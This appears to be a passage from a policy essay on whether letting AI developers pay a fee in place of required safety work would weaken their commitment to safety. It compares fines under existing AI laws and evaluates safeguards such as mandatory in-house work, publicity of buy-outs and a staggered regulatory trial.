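If commitment is real but fragile, a price could damage it. As the previous section argued, a price can hold back a safety team only where leaders already value the work at more than the price. Anthropic may be such a company. At its stated run rate in May 2026 of $47 billion a year, it would take in about $5.4 billion in six weeks. If the delay cost it even 1% of that, or $54 million, it gave up more for safety than the $40 million fee in the earlier example. If Anthropic's finance department came to measure the value of safety by the fee, leaders could find the next delay harder to justify.

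If developers do safety work mainly in response to accidents, laws and rivals, there would be little internal commitment for a fee to weaken. A fee could even help, because a company would also owe it in years when no recent accident had drawn its leaders' attention to safety. The main danger would be a fee so low that developers paid it without thinking, as the European luxury carmakers did with their fuel-economy fines.

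Both readings may be true of the same company, with committed researchers working for executives who respond mostly to outside pressure. Charging the company when it skips safety work could then lead the executives to approve more safety work, but also convince some of the researchers that the company no longer believed in it.

Safety effort rises after accidents, and legislators often act then, so a law's effect would also be easy to misjudge. Suppose a developer does 10 units of safety work out of conviction, and 6 more for a year after an accident. During that year a payable floor takes effect, and its price adds 2 units to what the developer would otherwise do. Once the alarm has passed, the developer does 12 units. Compared with the 16 units it did just before the law, the price would seem to have crowded out 4 units, when it had actually added 2. Several years of data from before the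 law would help to avoid this mistake.

No leading developer appears to publish the share of its staff, computing power or budget that goes to safety. Anthropic has said how many people it moved to safety work but not how many were already doing it, and some of those it moved went to reliability and privacy, which a legislator might not count as safety research. If a payment option came into force now, nobody outside the companies could tell whether developers were doing less safety work of their own.

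### The fines in existing laws

Some AI laws penalise developers for breaching safety duties, but paying the penalty doesn't release them from the duty. Under California's SB 53, the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish its safety framework, doesn't report a serious incident, makes false statements about risk or breaks the promises in its framework. A developer penalised for not reporting an incident still has to report it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Article 101 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, also penalise breaches. None of the three laws requires developers to devote a minimum share of their research to safety, so a developer can shrink its safety team without breaking them unless it has promised otherwise.

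The next table compares the largest fines with Anthropic's revenue at $47 billion a year, or about $89,000 a minute.

| Charge | Maximum | Time Anthropic would take to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days |
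| Buy-out of 8 units in the earlier example | $40 million | 7.5 hours |

The EU would calculate its fine from the previous financial year's turnover, so for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the maximum would be less than 11 days of current revenue. That is still more than a thousand times the Californian maximum. A company could break the Californian rules several times with little financial effect, although fines for separate violations can add up and a public case would damage its reputation.

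This makes the American laws a modest test of commitment. If a developer spends $10 million a year to follow its framework when the fine for a breach would be $1 million, the fine can explain at most $1 million of that spending. As with the American carmakers, the rest could come from conscience or from fear of customers, investors or Congress.

A developer can also avoid California's fine by promising less. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* argues that state laws don't guarantee that developers' frameworks are adequate, and that developers can revise their commitments at will. SB 53 requires a company to publish and explain major changes to its framework, but doesn't forbid weakening it. A developer therefore takes on legal risk by making an ambitious promise instead of a vague one. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but reports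 attributed the change to competition, and there is no sign that the law was the reason.

The White House pact that the leading developers signed in late September 2026 has no fines. According to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, the 308-word agreement calls for them to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, called it "no substitute for hard law". ARI writes that the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases without specifying its criteria. If so, an outsider can't always tell whether a company delayed a release out of caution or because an official objected.

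### Money for outside research

Developers already pay for some outside safety research, although no law requires it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund totals more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, so the grant could pay for about six large projects or about a hundred small ones. OpenAI has no influence over which projects the fund chooses.

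OpenAI presents the grant as an addition to its own work. Its researchers have access to its most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can pursue theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans. The fund supports work in fields such as game theory and cryptography. If that division of labor holds, the grant replaces little of OpenAI's own work, because it funds research that OpenAI wouldn't have done itself.

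Other developers contribute through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead describes the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research on reducing the risks of frontier models. Rivals who pay into a common fund share the cost of research that could benefit them all, so even a selfish company has some reason to contribute.

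Anthropic has promised far larger gifts for other purposes. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that the company would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved, and that it had committed $200 million to studying the economic effects of AI. At the company's end-of-November value of $1.3 trillion, the shares would be worth about $65 billion. The fund may help workers who lose their jobs to AI, but Anthropic hasn't said that the fund will pay for safety research. Through moral licensing, such generosity could make executives feel that they have done enough for the public. Anthropic moved more staff to safety within weeks of announcing the fund, which doesn't support that worry but isn't enough evidence to rule it out.

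No published evidence shows that any of these payments replaced a developer's own safety work, but that means little because the companies don't release the figures that would reveal it. A researcher would need to know how many people and chips a developer assigned to alignment before and after it began funding outsiders, and how those numbers changed at a rival that funded none. Even if the figures showed that these payments hadn't replaced internal work, payments under a payable floor might. A company that gives $7.5 million today gets no reduction in any duty to do its own research, whereas under a payable floor it would pay to get that reduction.

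## Could a payment option be designed to keep internal commitment?

A legislator who wants the savings from a payment option but worries that it would weaken developers' commitment to safety could attach conditions to it. Some existing laws and proposals contain such conditions, and experiments have tested a few, though never at an AI developer. Each condition guards against one way payment might weaken commitment, so it helps only if payment does weaken commitment in that way.

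### A price above the cost of the work

In the worked example, a high enough price led the developer to do all 20 units of safety work even when it had no commitment left. A high price therefore makes the amount of safety work depend less on commitment, but it may not preserve that commitment. It also avoids suggesting to developers that officials think a shortfall hardly matters.

The evidence on motives is less encouraging. In Sooy's experiment, a stronger fine led more people to meet the legal minimum but did not lead more people to exceed it. A developer that does 20 units of safety work to avoid a fee may be no more careful about dangers that the floor doesn't cover.

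The regulator would also have to know what the work costs, including the capability research a developer gives up, and developers would have a reason to understate it. A rough solution is to tie the price to each developer's own budget. One per cent of a $600 million research budget is $6 million, so a price of one and a half times that would be $9 million a unit. The price would rise with the budget, unlike America's fuel-economy fines, which lost value to inflation. But a higher price also makes it more profitable to relabel engineers as safety staff.

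If the fee exceeded every developer's cost of doing the safety work, nobody would pay it, and the floor would in effect be strict. Tradable credits would keep more flexibility. Developers could still trade at $5 million a unit, and the $9 million fee would apply only to those that neither did the work nor bought credits. This would preserve the savings from trade, but developers could still avoid the work cheaply by buying credits, so any harm from having that option would remain.

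### Work that nobody can buy out

Developers could be required to do some safety work themselves, with no option to pay instead. Suppose a developer has to do 12 of its 20 units of safety work and can buy out only the other eight. The 12 might consist of testing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents, since this work needs access to the company's own systems and informs decisions about them. A university could do some of the interpretability research instead.

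Requiring a core of in-house safety work would guarantee that at least some safety staff are present when the company decides whether to release a model. It would also make it harder to confuse paying for missing research with paying for permission to endanger the public.

The evidence for this is indirect. Inspections with penalties reduced workplace injuries, but employers in those workplaces could not pay instead of guarding their machines. The nuclear guidance INSAG-4 accepts outside help only as a supplement to competent staff. No known study compares a duty that companies can partly buy out with one they can buy out completely.

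Developers could also treat the core as a target, as most participants in Sooy's plant case did with the legal minimum. A developer that would have done 18 units might decide that 12 was the real requirement and pay for the rest. Developers would lobby to have their cheapest work counted as core, and officials would struggle to judge those claims.

### Paying and still owing the work

In the European Union's emissions trading system, a company must surrender an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and it can buy allowances from other companies. *Article 16 Penalties*, from the directive behind the system, sets a penalty of €100 for each tonne emitted without an allowance. A company that pays the penalty must still surrender the missing allowances the following year. Governments must also publish the names of companies in breach.

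The system therefore has both a price and a sanction, in Cooter's sense. Companies can obey the law by buying allowances, but a company that pays the penalty has broken the law and still owes the allowances.

Under a similar rule, a developer that was eight units short would pay $40 million and owe 28 units the next year instead of 20. If each unit costs $7 million to complete, each late unit would cost $12 million in total, including the $5 million payment. Because paying would only delay the work, the option would help a young company that can't hire enough safety researchers this year, but not one that never wants to do the work. It should also make moral licensing harder, since executives can't easily feel they have settled a debt when it appears in next year's target.

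Many employers ignore a similar provision in Germany's disability levy law. The EU rule should be harder to ignore because it adds a definite number to the next year's obligation. But we can't tell from the directive whether companies feel more bound by a duty that remains after they pay.

Delay is also more dangerous for some safety work than for emissions allowances. A company can make up a missing allowance the next year, but testing a model a year after its release may be too late. The rule therefore suits long-term research better than pre-release tests. Shortfalls could also keep growing. A developer that did only 12 units every year would owe 28 in the second year and 36 in the third. The regulator would eventually have to waive the shortfall or impose a harsher penalty than a fee, such as a halt to new training.

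### Rewards for doing more than last year

A credit scheme would pay the developer that already does 28 units for work it was going to do anyway. To avoid this, the 25% tax credit described in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would go only to companies that spend more than they did the year before, a condition called maintenance of effort. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains that this rule is meant to encourage new research instead of subsidising what companies already do. Companies would also have to publish a safety policy, and the credit would end after ten years.

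The rule works less well in Haykel's example, where a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research gets 25% of the whole amount, or $10 million. It would get the full $10 million if it had spent $39.9 million the year before, an increase of only $100,000, but nothing if it had spent $41 million. A credit on the increase alone would remove this jump, but it would pay only $25,000 for the extra $100,000. Haykel also treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, and that exemption would be worth $2.1 million at the American corporate rate of 21%.

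Under either version, a company that doubled its safety spending in one year would make the next year's credit much harder to earn, so it would do better to increase spending gradually. A company could also earn the credit while safety's share of its research budget fell. For example, if its research budget doubled from $200 million to $400 million and its safety spending rose from $40 million to $41 million, safety's share would fall from 20% to about 10%.

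For a safety floor, it would make more sense to measure the share of research a developer devotes to safety. A developer could buy out units only if that share was at least as large as last year's. This would stop a weak developer from using payment to shrink its safety team, but it wouldn't stop a strong one from dropping from 28 units to 20, because that developer would have no shortfall to buy out. Rewarding growth might prevent such a drop, but it could also make the developer's safety work look less like conviction.

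The proposed credit covers eight broad areas, including fairness, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. Such a broad list makes it easier for a company to relabel ordinary product work to claim the credit. The duty to publish findings would at least let outsiders see some of the work it funded.

### Publishing each buy-out

If buy-outs were secret, a developer could pay instead of doing safety work and still present itself as cautious. A regulator could instead publish each buy-out, with the number of units and the amount paid.

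The best evidence on publicity comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American regulator, began issuing press releases about serious violators. According to Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), it generally did so when the penalty passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Employers fined slightly less than the cutoff are probably much like those fined slightly more, and Johnson used this similarity to estimate the effect of the publicity itself.

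A press release led to 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Injuries also fell, which makes it less likely that employers had just become better at hiding violations. In *Regulation by Shaming*, slides for a later talk, Johnson (2022) reported improvements up to 50 kilometres away.

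Employers seem to have acted because they feared how their workers would react. Workplaces improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association. AI researchers also have some power because rival companies are eager to hire them, but they can use it inside their own company only if they feel safe objecting. Some OpenAI staff may not feel safe doing so after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

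These findings show that publicity puts pressure on employers, but they don't show that it makes employers care more. Publicity could still support commitment inside a developer by showing staff that their company did the safety work when its rivals paid.

The comparison is weaker in one important way, because OSHA was naming employers that had broken the law, while a list of buy-outs would name companies that had used a lawful option. If most of the industry appeared on the list each year, readers might conclude that paying was normal, as carmakers may have done after seeing rivals pay fuel-economy fines. Publicity would probably work best if buy-outs were rare, which may require a high price or a limit on how many units a developer can buy out.

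### Who approves the payment, and who bears it?

Requiring the head of safety to approve each buy-out would deal with the problem that executives make the choice while researchers lose the project. She could refuse, or agree only if her team got more computing power for something else. That would give her some influence even at a company that had previously ignored her.

The powerful privacy officers in Mulligan and Bamberger's interviews often controlled an approval that other teams needed, which offers some support for this idea. But executives could appoint somebody agreeable or press her to sign, and the company could cite her signature as proof that the shortfall was safe. She would need legal protection like that of German data protection officers. A milder rule would have her send a written opinion to the board and the regulator, which would reduce her bargaining power but also give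 executives less reason to replace her.

The law could also make the executive who approves a buy-out pay part of it from his bonus. In *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, Huo and Sooy tested the effect of who bears a fine. They put 369 students into groups of three, each with a manager, a coworker and an investor. Regulations required the manager to give the investor all of the firm's profit, but a manager who gave 80% faced no fine. One who gave nothing had a 50% chance of an audit and a fine. In some groups only the manager would be fined, while in others the coworker would be fined too and the manager's fine stayed the same.

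| What the manager gave | Only the manager fined | Coworker fined too |
|---|---|---|
| All of the profit | 23.5% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 47.1% | 70.9% |
| Nothing | 29.4% | 20.0% |

When a coworker was also at risk, fewer managers did what the regulation called for and more did only what it enforced. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Huo and Sooy think managers who gave 80% could tell themselves they were protecting a colleague, which made it easier to forget the investor. The size of the fine did not change this pattern. The percentages are rough because only 123 people played the manager and only 21 of them gave everything.

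An executive might similarly see doing the bare minimum as protecting the company's budget. But managers in the experiment always paid the fine themselves, so it did not test what happens when a charge moves from the company to the executive. The experiment is more useful as a warning against taking the money from a bonus pool that the executive shares with the researchers. Participants who played coworkers and investors expected the opposite result, so a legislator could easily get this wrong too.

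If an executive were charged personally, the company could raise his salary to make up for it, and he would have more reason to hide a shortfall.

### Does it help to call the payment a penalty?

Some evidence suggests that how a law presents a payment matters even if the amount stays the same. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014), in *A fine is a more effective financial deterrent when framed retributively and extracted publicly*, told people who had signed up for an experiment that they would be fined for arriving late. Punctuality improved only when the fine was described as punishment rather than compensation and people expected to pay it publicly.

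In *Are All 'Legal Dollars' Created Equal?*, Feldman and Teichman asked 420 Israeli students to imagine owning a fertiliser factory that could take a new order only by dumping a chemical in a lake, which would raise a neighbouring factory's costs. The payment was always 100,000 shekels, but they varied its timing, certainty and recipient as well as its description. Students answered on a scale from 1 to 10.

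| When the factory pays | Willingness to produce, neighbour paid | Willingness to produce, state paid | How unethical, neighbour paid | How unethical, state paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In advance, for certain | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Afterwards, for certain | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Afterwards, if caught or sued | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 7.1 |

Students were most willing to go ahead when they could pay the neighbour in advance, the arrangement most like a purchase, and least willing when the state was certain to fine them afterwards. The scenario was a business dispute with no damage to health or the environment, so their views may not carry over to a public danger.

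The recipient of the charge also mattered in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019), where people accepted payment for a task and could then leave the work to a partner. A charge paid to the partner did not change average performance, because public-spirited participants did less and self-interested ones did more. When the charge went to the experimenter, public-spirited participants became more likely to keep to the contract.

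The evidence on when to collect payment is conflicting. *Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) tested 201 people who could take money from somebody else, with a fixed charge either before or after taking it. Charging first reduced the total amount taken, while charging afterwards had no significant effect. Participants never saw the words "fee" or "fine", so the experiment tested the timing of the charge, not its name. People in the pay-first group had to say whether they wanted to pay, which may have made some of them reconsider.

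Renaming the payment would therefore probably do little if the law still allowed developers to pay and owe nothing more. GM's fines were officially penalties, and GM still described paying them as a way to comply. Changing who receives the payment looks more promising. A payment to the treasury looks more like a punishment than a payment to outside safety researchers does, but it funds no research. The government could put the fees into its general budget and set funding for outside research separately, though taxpayers would have to cover the cost when few developers paid.

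### How much flexibility would be left?

Economists might object that these safeguards remove the reasons for having a payment option. A high price makes paying worthwhile for fewer developers, a mandatory core rules out some sensible exchanges, and a duty that survives payment means developers only postpone the work they paid to avoid. A veto or a personal charge could block buy-outs that would have harmed nobody. A legislator who wanted all of these conditions might as well choose a strict floor, which would have the same effect with less paperwork.

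A partial option could still keep most of the savings, however, because the last few units of safety work usually cost a developer the most. Suppose the 13th unit costs it $5.5 million and each further unit costs $0.5 million more, so that the 20th costs $9 million. Outside researchers can do equally good work for $5 million a unit. Buying out all eight units would save $18 million. Buying out only the four most expensive would save $13 million, so **half of the buy-outs would bring 72% of the saving.**

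This depends on the developer being free to choose which units to buy out. If the core includes work that only the developer's most sought-after researchers can do, the law may rule out the most valuable buy-outs. And if every unit costs the same, allowing half of the buy-outs brings only half the saving.

Some safeguards restrict developers less than others. A developer that has to publish its buy-outs can still make them at the same price. One that has to do a small core of pre-release testing itself could still leave much of the remaining research to outsiders. Together with a limit on how many units a developer can buy out, these two safeguards seem a better starting point than a veto or a charge on managers, because they would keep more of the savings and are easier to check. But the case for them still rests on evidence from other industries and on reasoning about costs.

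### A test that a regulator could run

A regulator could learn more by randomly dividing developers into two groups and introducing the payment option to each group at a different time, as in this timetable.

| Year | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting only | Reporting only |
| 2 | Strict floor | Strict floor |
| 3 | Payment option | Strict floor |
| 4 | Payment option | Payment option |
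| 5 | Strict floor | Payment option |

Each developer would report how many safety staff it has, how many leave, and what share of its computing power goes to safety. The regulator would fix the definitions before the first year and check samples of the work, since a developer could otherwise hide a fall in safety work by relabelling other work as safety. An independent body would survey staff anonymously, asking, for example, whether they expect management to delay a release over a safety concern and whether they see safety work as a duty or a budget decision.

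The third year would give the clearest comparison, because only group A could pay. Group A's safety headcount would probably fall compared with group B's, but the price alone could cause that. A fall below the first year's level would be stronger evidence of crowding out, especially if staff also reported a weaker sense of duty or the company became slower to report incidents.

In the fifth year, the strict floor would push group A's headcount back up whether or not commitment had recovered, so to judge commitment the regulator would have to look at staff surveys, departures and any safety work beyond the floor.

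The main obstacle is the small number of frontier developers. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose three for group A, so even the most extreme result would have a 1 in 20 chance of arising by luck. With ten, there would be 252 ways to choose five, so including smaller companies would help, though they may respond differently from the largest ones.

Developers also affect each other. If group A used the payment option to move researchers to capabilities work, group B might feel pressure to do less safety work beyond its floor, and the comparison would understate the harm. Staff who move between companies would make the groups harder to compare, so the survey should record where people worked before. With such small groups, an accident at one developer could distort the comparison, so the regulator should publish each company's results as well as the averages.
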